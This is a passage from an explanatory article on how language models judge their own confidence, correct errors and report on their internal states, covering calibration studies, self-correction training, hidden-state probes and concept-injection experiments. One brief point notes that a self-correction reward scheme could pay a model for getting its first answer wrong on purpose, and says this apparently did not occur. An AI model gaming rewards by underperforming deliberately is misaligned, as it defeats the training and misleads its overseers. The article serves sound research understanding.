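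Nakkiran and colleagues used a closely related measure. They collected 50 replies to each question, grouped them (for most tasks, using another language model), and took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, base models of any size were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

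The researchers predicted this from their theory, which requires the model to estimate roughly what it will answer before it starts writing. They tested this by training small additions to several base models to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were predicted most accurately also tended to be the best calibrated.

### Twenty models asked to keep or withdraw their answers

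A model can also express doubt by withdrawing an answer. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 questions covering six areas, including learning, attention and social reasoning. In five of the areas, each model answered a question and then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. The main measure is the percentage of wrong answers withdrawn minus the percentage of right answers withdrawn. A model that withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores 30 points.

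| Model | Rank for accuracy | Difference in withdrawal rates | Rank for difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1 | 14.6 points | 9 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 4 | 1.5 points | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | −1.0 points | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 27.9 points | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 39.4 points | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 31.6 points | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | 5.1 points | 17 |

Cacioli describes the two rankings as largely inverted. The pattern is loose, since GPT-5.4 nano ranked near the bottom of both, but the results do show that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it monitors itself. Five models, including four versions of Gemini, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 instead withdrew more than 90% of its answers, even though all its answers in four of the areas were right.

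Larger models were not always better. In the area designed to test calibration, the difference in withdrawal rates fell from 30 to 11 points with size among Qwen models, but rose from 17 to 28 among GPT-5.4 models. It barely changed with size among Gemma models.

The scores for individual areas may be unreliable because accurate models make few mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 93 points in one area depends on just two errors, since it answered 86 of 88 questions correctly. Each model also took the test only once, and a change of five percentage points in the cut-offs Cacioli used to classify the models would reclassify about half of them.

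Keeping every answer also doesn't prove that a model lacks a useful estimate of uncertainty. In those five areas, keeping or withdrawing an answer had no effect on the score, so a model had no reason to withdraw one it thought was probably wrong. In the sixth area, the score did depend on a choice the model made before answering. It could answer directly for full credit if right, ask for a hint and earn at most half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli interprets as a failure to regulate itself. But under these rules a model should answer directly whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right, and Sonnet 4.6 earned 91% of the available credit.

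On six trick questions in the learning area, 17 of the 20 models got every answer wrong, kept all six answers and bet that they were right. As in the Sydney example, the models did not detect their own errors, but here models from different companies shared the same failure.

### Asking about effort instead of confidence

"How confident are you?" may not be the best question to ask a model. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 38 tasks in eight subject areas, from coding to understanding people. After each answer, the model rated its confidence and six other things from 1 to 10. Three concerned competence: the effort the task took, how well the model understood it, and its ability to do it. The other three were closer to feelings, such as how pleasant the task was.

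Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted mistakes at least as well as confidence did. On the standard tasks, the best single rating had an AUROC about 10 percentage points higher than confidence for commercial models and 8 points higher for open ones. On harder tasks, the gains were 7 and 9 points, respectively. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best rating for each model after seeing the results. But effort was the best rating most often, and it was less over-optimistic than confidence. Ratings related to feelings were of little use.

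Effort ratings were most useful for problems that required reasoning, while confidence and ability ratings did better when the model mainly had to recall a fact. This makes sense, since recalling the wrong fact takes no more effort than recalling the right one. Effort ratings remained useful after the researchers accounted for question length, answer length and an outside rating of difficulty. Larger models also reported less effort on the same tasks. The ratings therefore seem to reflect more than how hard a question looks, though this doesn't establish that a model has access to its own states.

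The researchers also tested whether models could use these judgements to decide when to abstain. On the hard tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 28% of the time when it had to answer everything. When it could abstain, 32% of the answers it gave were right, and this rose to 39% when it first considered how much effort the task would take. The last two percentages exclude tasks it skipped but might have got right.

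Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 53.2% at best, because it rarely abstained when it should have. Yet its ratings before answering helped predict which questions it would get wrong. In Nelson and Narens's terms, it had some monitoring but little control. A similar gap can affect agents, which have to forecast their success before starting a long task.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

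Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which often makes them more accurate. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether this also improves their confidence ratings, using four models and some of their tasks. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, or for a separate confidence rating at each step, improved discrimination, especially in the two open models. But a simple effort rating worked much better in those two models, with AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.83.

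Liu and colleagues report contrary evidence from another study, in which long reasoning made models more accurate but worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. That study used only tasks that involved manipulating digits, so its result may not apply more widely.

Reasoning has a different effect when confidence is measured by how often a model's answers agree. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason through school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 replies, so the models were underconfident. The theory's explanation is that reasoning makes answers more accurate but removes a condition for calibration, which is that the model can predict its answer before it begins. A model that has to work out an answer usually can't do this.

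## From 2023: language models asked, then trained, to correct their own errors

A good confidence estimate can stop a model from giving a wrong answer, but it can't supply the right one. That takes self-correction, which means finding and repairing one's own error before anyone else points it out. The three steps are noticing the error, locating it and repairing it, and each can fail separately. A bookkeeper whose two totals should match but differ by £270 has noticed an error, but may take all afternoon to locate it. If the wrong entry came from a receipt that has since faded, the bookkeeper can find the error and still be unable to repair it.

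### Asking a model to review its work

In 2023, several groups reported that language models gave better answers after reviewing their own work. In Self-Refine, by Aman Madaan and colleagues, a model wrote a draft, criticised it and rewrote it. In Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, a model that had failed at a task wrote a note about what had gone wrong and read it before trying again. Both methods used extra prompts instead of further training.

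Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined where such gains came from. In some earlier experiments, including those with Reflexion, researchers had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model reviewed only its wrong answers. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the answer key, for up to two rounds. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

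| Model | Test | First answer | Reviewed with the answer key | Reviewed without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Combining several facts | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | School maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | Combining several facts | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

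Accuracy rose in all six cases with the answer key and fell in all six without it. The last test had only 100 questions, so its smaller differences are weak evidence.

Even the gains with the answer key may owe little to reviewing. Each common-sense question has five options. Picking at random from the untried options whenever the key marked an answer wrong would fix a quarter of the errors in the first round and a third of the remainder in the second, or half in total. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers.

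Huang and colleagues found a different flaw in a Self-Refine experiment, in which a model had to write text that met a set of requirements. The review prompt explained the requirements more fully than the first-draft prompt. With the original prompts, reviewing raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full requirements in the first-draft prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8 and reviewing lowered this to 75.1.

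They also tested debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. On school maths, a debate that used nine responses reached 83.0% accuracy, lower than the 88.2% reached by taking the most common of nine independent answers.

### Why reviewing made answers worse

Reviewing helps only if a model fixes more answers than it spoils. If a is its accuracy at the first attempt, f the share of wrong answers it fixes and s the share of right answers it spoils, then

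change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × s

The more accurate a model is, the harder it is to improve its accuracy through self-correction. GPT-4 gave about 21 right answers in school maths for every wrong one. Even if it had fixed half of its errors, changing more than 2.4% of its right answers to wrong ones would have lowered its overall accuracy.

A model is also poorly placed to find its own errors. In the earlier example of an actor and a monitor, the monitor was useful because its errors were independent of the actor's. Here the same parameters produce both the answer and the review, so a false belief stored in them can affect both. The two also share context, because the model reads its own solution, including the faulty step, before judging it. A model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital will probably approve that answer. It is more likely to catch an accidental slip, which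 it might not repeat on a fresh attempt.

Huang and colleagues add that, if the original prompt was good, the first answer should already be about the best the model can give. A request to review it adds no information about the question but may suggest that something is wrong. This is especially harmful when the other options look plausible, as in the common-sense test. The researchers tried three wordings of the request, and none improved on the first answers. On school maths, the older Llama 2 model's score fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5%, depending on the wording.

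Running a program to see whether it works is different, because the result is new evidence from outside the model.

### Rewarding a better second attempt

An obvious next step is to train a model on examples of successful corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition maths problems. The model solved each problem, read a message suggesting there might be an error, and answered again. Before this training, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

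Training the model on its own successful corrections made the fall in accuracy slightly larger, probably because the first answer was wrong in every example. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed the same removed the fall, but the model then changed few of its answers. With another set of examples, it learned to correct the original model's errors but got worse at correcting its own, because training had changed which errors it made and the examples no longer matched them.

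The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers at the second attempt. Accuracy rose at both attempts, but the gap between them did not widen. A model can earn the full reward on its training problems either by learning to improve its answers or by learning to answer correctly the first time and then repeat itself, and this model learned to repeat itself.

Their solution, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model earns rewards for its second attempt while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. This breaks the habit of repetition. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the model also gets a bonus in proportion to the change between them:

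bonus = α × (score of second attempt − score of first attempt)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The table shows the rewards if α is 2.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for right answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

Adding up the rewards in this way means a model could earn more by getting its first attempt wrong on purpose. That doesn't seem to have happened, since first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%. Second-attempt accuracy reached 64.4%.

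The second attempt therefore lowered accuracy by 11.2 percentage points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Nearly all of this improvement came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which it did on 15.8% of all problems before training and 1.4% after. The share of problems on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. SCoRe mainly taught the model when to keep its answer, which the answer key had determined in the 2023 experiments.

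The pattern was different for programming, where Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro. The share of problems where the model fixed a wrong answer rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, and the share where it spoiled a right one fell from 4.9% to 3.0%. Unlike debate, the method also did better than taking the most common answer from the same number of independent attempts. With 32 solutions per maths problem, taking the most common answer from 32 independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4%, while using half of the solutions for corrections raised it by 10.5%.

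### Learning to check from final answers alone

SCoRe rewarded correction directly. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model could learn to check its work without such a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained on maths, programming and logic problems without showing it examples of how to reason. Fixed rules rewarded the model only for getting the final answer right and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

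For each problem, the model made 16 attempts, and the training procedure compared their rewards:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

Training then made every part of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, eight with a check and eight without. Five of the attempts with a check reach the right answer, but only three of the others do. Half of the 16 are right, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages add up to +2 for the attempts with a check and −2 for those without. Over many problems, checking therefore becomes more common, even though the rules don't reward it directly.

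R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its solutions grew much longer, and words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wrong" became five to seven times as frequent. In one solution, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through an equation, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment", and started again. The word "wait" was rare for the first 4,000 training steps and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution at about step 8,200, which may explain part of the increase.

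This result changes the claim about well-specified problems. R1-Zero's problems had fixed answers and a fixed test of success, but training on them still produced a form of self-monitoring, because checking raised the model's score. An ImageNet classifier gave its answer in a single pass, so it had no chance to act on a sign of an error. R1-Zero could write thousands of tokens before its final answer, and only that answer counted, so it lost no points for errors it corrected along the way.

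The same scoring rewarded a model for doubting its answer only when the doubt led to a better one. If a model detected a possible error but could not fix it, admitting this did not raise its score, because a blank got no more credit for accuracy than a wrong answer. This scoring is relevant to whether reasoning models abstain when they should.

### Errors in a model's own text

Training on final answers also seems to remove an odd weakness. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, investigated whether models overlook errors because they lack the necessary knowledge or because the errors are in their own text. Tsui took a mistake, such as giving the sum of 1 and 1 as 3, and placed it either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The model then continued from there. The measure compares how often the model still reached the right answer:

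blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply / accuracy after the same error from the user)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 60% of the user's errors but only 24% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 60%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models without reasoning training, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

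The models usually had the knowledge they needed. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. It raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's V3 from 57% to 90%, close to that of a version of R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from V3.

Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training. People who write example replies for an assistant normally write polished ones, so few examples include a mistake and its correction. In the ordinary training collections Tsui examined, a typical reply contained no words such as "wait" or "hmm", compared with 30 in one large collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 of these reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected errors in their own text better than errors in text from others.

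However, Tsui had inserted these mistakes, so they were not really the models' own. Tsui also collected errors that models had made naturally and failed to correct, then showed them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and these are the errors they could have caught in their own work but didn't. The rest may include many that the models could not recognise anywhere, as we would expect when the checker shares the author's false beliefs. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many everyday mistakes models would catch if reminded to check.

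### Reconsidering that changes nothing

A model that writes "wait" has not necessarily found an error. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined 3,427 maths solutions from each of eight reasoning models, including R1. They used another language model to mark each point where a solution reached a possible answer, and counted everything after the first such point as reconsidering.

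More than 90% of the models' reconsideration left the answer unchanged, and in most cases less than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reconsideration used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These numbers understate how well checking works. A check that confirms a right answer has worked, and an accurate model has few errors to correct. The count also leaves out mistakes a model caught before its first answer. But the models reconsidered more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what good monitoring would produce. Liu and colleagues also cite research in which reasoning models reinforced their errors by reflecting on them.

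Training on solutions that continue past the first answer can make a model more accurate, even if reconsidering rarely changes the answer. Kang and colleagues cut solutions off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then trained two ordinary models on each set, keeping the total amount of text the same. The models trained on the longest solutions were 4.05 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. The researchers suggest that models learn several ways to approach the same problem from long solutions.

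Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, cite an experiment in which committing early to a bad approach reduced accuracy by nearly 20%, and later checking almost never made up the loss. They propose that a model should judge a problem's difficulty and choose a method before it starts, as Nelson and Narens described people doing, but they have not tested the idea.

### Reading correctness from internal activity

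A model may also contain information about its errors that never appears in its text. Researchers look for this with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes as input the model's hidden states, the numbers passed from one layer to the next. The probe is trained on answers marked right or wrong to predict whether an answer is right. It works much like the networks that learned to bet on other networks.

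Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on six open reasoning models to judge whether each intermediate answer was right. The probes generally had an AUROC above 0.7 on the kind of problem used to train them, and the best exceeded 0.9. Their calibration error was usually 10% or less. In one model, a probe could predict whether an answer would be right well before the model had written it, though less accurately than afterwards. A similar model without reasoning training gave much weaker results, so the training may have strengthened the signal.

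The models made poor use of this information. When Zhang and colleagues stopped a model as soon as the probe rated an answer as very likely correct, it used up to 24% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the probe added control that the model lacked. But a probe trained on school maths had an AUROC of only 0.56 on logic puzzles, barely above chance.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with a model's stated confidence. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95, while stated confidence had only 0.67. On a scale of 1 to 5, the model rated its confidence at 4.87 on average when it was right and 4.55 when it was wrong. The probe's AUROC was the highest on new problems, where probes for four other models scored between 0.72 and 0.85.

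Yuan and colleagues then generated 12 solutions to each problem and kept the one that the probe rated least likely to be wrong. At least one of the 12 was right on 88% of problems, but the solution they kept was right on only 62%. The most common answer was right on 75%.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 should do better than that, unless it mostly detects which questions are hard. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then answers a hard one ten times and gets one right. A probe that gives every answer to the easy question the same high score, and every answer to the hard one the same low score, has an AUROC of 0.90 but can't help choose between two answers to the same question.

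Difficulty seems to explain much, but not all, of what probes detect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions that already accounted for difficulty, but could still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Yuan and colleagues also found higher error scores for wrong solutions than for right ones to the same problem, although the difference was small in one of their four models.

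### Noticing an error without being able to fix it

Better error detection would not have helped the models in Yuan and colleagues' experiments much. Accuracy fell by 3 percentage points when the models retried every problem, and rose by only 1 point when they retried only the problems they had got wrong, which requires perfect detection. With the same kind of help, GPT-3.5 had gained more than 8 points on school maths in 2023. Yuan and colleagues used harder problems and smaller models, which may have left more errors that the models could not repair.

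Tsui cites work by Gladys Tyen and colleagues, who attribute poor self-correction to models' difficulty in finding where their reasoning went wrong. According to the title of their paper, models can correct errors once they have the location.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested whether probes could supply it. They used two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and hard maths problems. For each wrong solution, they had the model start again from various points and counted how often it reached the right answer. This revealed three kinds of failure:

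- In more than half of the wrong solutions, the model rarely succeeded even when it started from the beginning, so the problem was beyond it.
- In some, the model could still have recovered from every point they tested.
- In the others, a fatal step turned a solution that the model could have rescued into one that it almost never could.

A probe trained on right and wrong final answers had an AUROC of 0.81 in both models, but a classifier that used only features of the text, such as sentence length and the frequency of remarks about checking, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe also did worst on solutions with a fatal step, where a warning would have been most useful. In the larger model, it gave 81% of these solutions at least an even chance of being right, compared with 47% of the solutions that the model could still have rescued.

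Finding the fatal step was harder still. Such steps tend to come late, so Subhnil and colleagues compared the probes with a rule that guesses a late step from the length of the solution alone. No single probe beat the rule, and one trained specifically to find the fatal step in the smaller model did not beat it in any of ten runs. The obstacle may be basic, because whether a step is fatal depends partly on what the model writes afterwards, which its hidden states may not yet determine.

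Most of these experiments used small models whose internal activity outside researchers can examine. The strongest commercial models may be better at finding and repairing their errors, but outsiders can't test them with probes. Any model will face some problems that it can't solve on any attempt. For those problems, the best use of a warning is to make the model stop and pass the problem to someone else.

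## From 2024: whether a model's reports about itself come from its own states

When a language model reports that it is unsure, the report may depend on the model's own state, such as how evenly it splits probability between two answers, or it may depend only on the question. Anyone who reads a question about medieval tax law can tell that it looks hard without searching their memory for the answer.

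Good calibration and discrimination can't show whether a model's reports about its confidence come from its own states. In an invented example, models A and B answer the same 100 questions, and each bases its confidence only on how hard a question looks.

| Questions | Number | A gets right | B gets right | Confidence of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Medium | 40 | 20 | the other 20 | 50% |
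| Hard | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, and both have an AUROC of 0.92. A's ratings predict B's results exactly as well as they predict A's. The models differ only on the 40 medium questions, where neither model's ratings predict which answers it will get right.

A model has self-access if it has information about its own states that an outside observer of the same inputs and outputs would lack. One test is whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model does. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found a slight advantage of this kind in two models. Each was slightly more confident on the questions that it could answer and the other could not.

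### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Felix Binder and colleagues tested this directly in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether its reply would favour a short-term or a long-term option, and a second model to predict the first from examples of its behaviour. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. The method worked on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones.

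One explanation is that the first model may partly compute the reply it would give and then report the result. Similarly, a person asked whether they would order tea or coffee can answer by making the choice. This is self-access by the definition above, because an outsider can't run the same computation. But it doesn't require a model to assess its own reliability, and a model may predict its own wrong answer perfectly without detecting that the answer is wrong.

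Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found no such advantage when they tested 21 open models' knowledge of language in 2025. They asked the models about grammar and likely next words, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to the text itself. A model's replies predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. Unlike these models, Binder's had been trained to predict their own behavior, which may explain the difference.

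### Twenty models with one sense of difficulty

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, applied the test to confidence. They gave 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, six sets of questions on general knowledge, law, maths and scientific programming. Before attempting each question, the model answered yes or no when asked whether it could solve it.

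On factual questions, the models behaved as though they shared one scale of difficulty and differed mainly in their threshold between yes and no. When two models disagreed about a question, the yes almost always came from the model that answered yes more often overall.

The shared scale also did not predict well which questions the models would get right. On general-knowledge questions from a test called SQuAD, a question's position on the confidence scale correlated at 0.59 with its position on a similar scale of performance. Most of this agreement came from very easy and very hard questions. When Moran and Whiting left out the questions on which nearly all the models were confident or unconfident, or nearly all right or wrong, the correlation fell to 0.23.

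Their main test compared the models in pairs. If one model reports that it can solve a problem and another reports that it can't, the first should do better on that problem. Moran and Whiting measured this with a correlation that is 1 if relative confidence always matches relative performance and 0 if it carries no information. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on one set of maths problems and 0.072 on another.

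Even these small values need not come from self-knowledge. If a strong model usually answers yes and a weak one usually answers no, their replies will often match their results, even if those replies don't depend on the particular question. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every set except the second set of maths problems.

That exception arose because reasoning models often solved the problem in their written reasoning before replying that they could solve it. The correlation was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, where its median was 0.129. When both models were of the same type, it was not statistically significant. Moran and Whiting therefore don't count the correlation as evidence of metacognition, which they define here as assessing an ability without exercising it.

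Their definition is stricter than some uses require. A model that tries a problem and gets stuck has accurate information about itself, and it can still decline to answer. But a trial attempt can take as much computing as an answer, so it is little help to a company that wants to know in advance which model should receive a question.

The yes-or-no format may also have hidden some self-knowledge, because a model that is 95% sure and one that is 60% sure both reply yes and are treated as equally confident. Moran and Whiting partly addressed this by asking one or two typical models on each test the same question 20 times and using the share of yes replies as a confidence rating. The average opinion of all 20 models still predicted a model's success better than its own rating did in nearly every case.

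The models' reasoning often contained better information about whether they would succeed than their replies did. Moran and Whiting built a simple classifier that used features of the question and counted words such as "maybe", "wait" and "stuck" in the reasoning. It predicted success better than the model's own rating on three of the six tests. On the legal questions, the classifier's AUROC was 0.79, while the rating's was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. A model can therefore show signs of difficulty in its reasoning and still reply that it can solve the problem.

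Moran and Whiting conclude that Claude's ratings of its own ability predict its own results no better than they predict Gemini's. This is strong evidence about what models report when simply asked, but weaker evidence about what they could learn to report, since Binder's models needed training to show their advantage.

### What training on one's own accuracy teaches

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the right option. The models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, so they could not solve a problem first and then report success.

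Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the researchers read each model's confidence from an added output instead of from its words, and the correlation on new topics rose to 0.73. The change of format may explain part of the rise, but Yax and colleagues were more interested in what the models had learned. They compared the trained confidence with accuracy and with a second quantity:

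output consistency = 1 − (entropy of the model's answers / highest possible entropy)

Consistency is 1 if a model always picks the same option and 0 if it is equally likely to pick any of them. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. Its accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong, but its consistency is 0.88 in both cases.

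On medical questions, one Qwen model's trained confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It was highly confident about many questions that it almost always got wrong. In arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

The explanation seems to be how similar the test questions were to the training questions. Yax and colleagues tested on topics left out of training, but kinds of arithmetic resemble each other much more than ophthalmology resembles the rest of medicine. When models trained on arithmetic answered questions about science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency instead. Across all the tests, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

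Yax and colleagues describe these as two forms of metacognition. Following consistency is *first-person* because the model uses a property of its own state, and it works on unfamiliar topics. Following accuracy is *third-person* because the model has learned from experience which kinds of question it gets right, as an outside observer could. Among the building blocks of self-monitoring, the first-person form provides an estimate of uncertainty, while the third-person form is closer to a record of abilities.

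The third-person form can correct an error that a model makes consistently, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital, but only on familiar topics. Yax and colleagues suggest that the first-person form may be unable to detect such errors. They cite evidence of a similar limitation in people, whose confidence in what they perceive follows the consistency of their judgements more closely than their accuracy.

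They also cite 2026 work by Kumaran, which found that the confidence models state in words tends to match whether they commit to an answer when they could opt out. This too suggests that confidence reflects how settled a model is on an answer. But these findings show self-access only if a model's confidence follows its own consistency more closely than another model's. If different models waver on the same questions, a model could estimate its consistency from the question alone.

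### Planted thoughts

Researchers can avoid the problem of shared difficulty by changing a model's internal state without changing the text. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this at Anthropic with a method called concept injection, which alters the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. To find the activation pattern for a concept such as "lightning", researchers can ask the model about lightning, record its activations, and subtract its average activations for many other concepts. They then add this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and ask whether it notices an injected thought.

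Someone reading the conversation cannot tell whether the researchers have injected anything, so if the model detects the injection and names the concept, its report must depend on its internal state.

The models sometimes succeeded, and the strongest detected and named the concept on about 20% of trials. The false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate, because a model that always claimed to notice something would detect every injection. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and found moderate detection rates with no false alarms across many wordings of the question.

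A monitor with a detection rate of 20% and no false alarms is informative only when it reports something. Suppose researchers inject a concept on 100 of 200 trials. The model reports 20 injections, all of them real. It reports nothing on the other 180 trials, but 80 of those contained an injection, so its silence is correct only 56% of the time.

Lindsey also tested whether models recognise their own words. Researchers can *prefill* a reply by writing part of it themselves so that it appears to come from the model. When they insert an irrelevant word and ask whether it was intentional, a model may say it wasn't. But it could do this just by noticing, as any reader could, that the word is out of place. Lindsey therefore injected the matching concept into the model's activations from before the word appeared, which made the model more likely to accept the word as its own. Lindsey concluded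 that some models can use a record of their earlier intentions to tell their own output from a prefill. People catch their slips in a similar way, by comparing the movements they intended with the ones they made.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect that something unusual had happened after an injection even when they could not reliably identify the injected concept. The models often made up an answer instead. Similarly, the volunteers in Dumsky's experiment with missing letters could report an error without knowing the right answer. Detecting that something is wrong, without knowing what, may be enough for a machine that only has to stop and ask for help.

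Macar and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that the injected pattern just makes a model more likely to answer yes. They found no single direction in the activations that could explain the reports in this way. Detection relied on many parts of the network, including some that responded to unusual activity. It improved by about 50% when the researchers removed the activity associated with refusing requests, and by about 75% when they added a pattern trained to improve detection.

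According to Macar, base models lack this ability, and it is strongest when a model replies in the assistant role it was trained for. Post-training therefore seems to improve this part of self-monitoring, although it often makes a model's confidence less accurate. One possible reason is that a base model has to continue text by anyone, so separating its own contributions from other people's is of little use to it, whereas an assistant has a continuing role in the conversation and replies to what others have written.

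The experiments show that some changes injected into a model's internal states can affect its reports about itself. They leave open whether signs of error that arise naturally, such as when a model is about to give a wrong date, also affect those reports.

Another 2025 study, by Li Ji-An and colleagues, used naturally occurring changes in a model's activations. It borrowed from neurofeedback, in which people watch a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. The researchers showed a model a series of sentences, each with a label calculated from the model's own activations while processing it. Models learned to predict the labels of new sentences and to shift their activations towards a requested label. They did better when the label reflected a pattern that was meaningful and accounted for much of the variation in their activations. The researchers concluded that models can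 monitor only a small part of their internal activity. The monitoring result is weaker evidence of self-access than concept injection is, because another model might have been able to predict a meaningful label by reading the sentence.

### The argument that models have no monitors

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that language models do not monitor themselves at all. They describe a model as taking a random walk from one token to the next, guided by probabilities learned from text, with nothing inside it that registers conflict, uncertainty or the likelihood of error. In their account, a model writes "I'm not sure" because the phrase is likely, without drawing on any internal signal of confidence. They add that a model must always produce an output, whereas people can withhold judgement.

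The experiments contradict the strongest form of this argument. Probes have found activity that distinguishes a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Concept injection, which changes a model's internal state but not the text it is given, can change the model's reports about itself. The point about output is also weak, because a model that outputs "I don't know" has abstained.

A model chooses one token at a time from a list of probabilities, but it is a mistake to infer from this how the model computes those probabilities. If an estimate of its own reliability would help it choose the next token, training could produce one.

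Quattrociocchi and colleagues are still right about the narrower claim that a phrase such as "I'm not sure" is not in itself evidence of an internal signal. Moran and Whiting's results suggest that models usually base such statements on how hard a question looks.

### The words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied which internal information can reach a model's reports. Working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they developed the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the words a model is ready to output at a given moment, whether or not it outputs them.

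A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates the activations. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer, both immediately and later in the text. They averaged the effect over 1,000 passages and used it to score every token:

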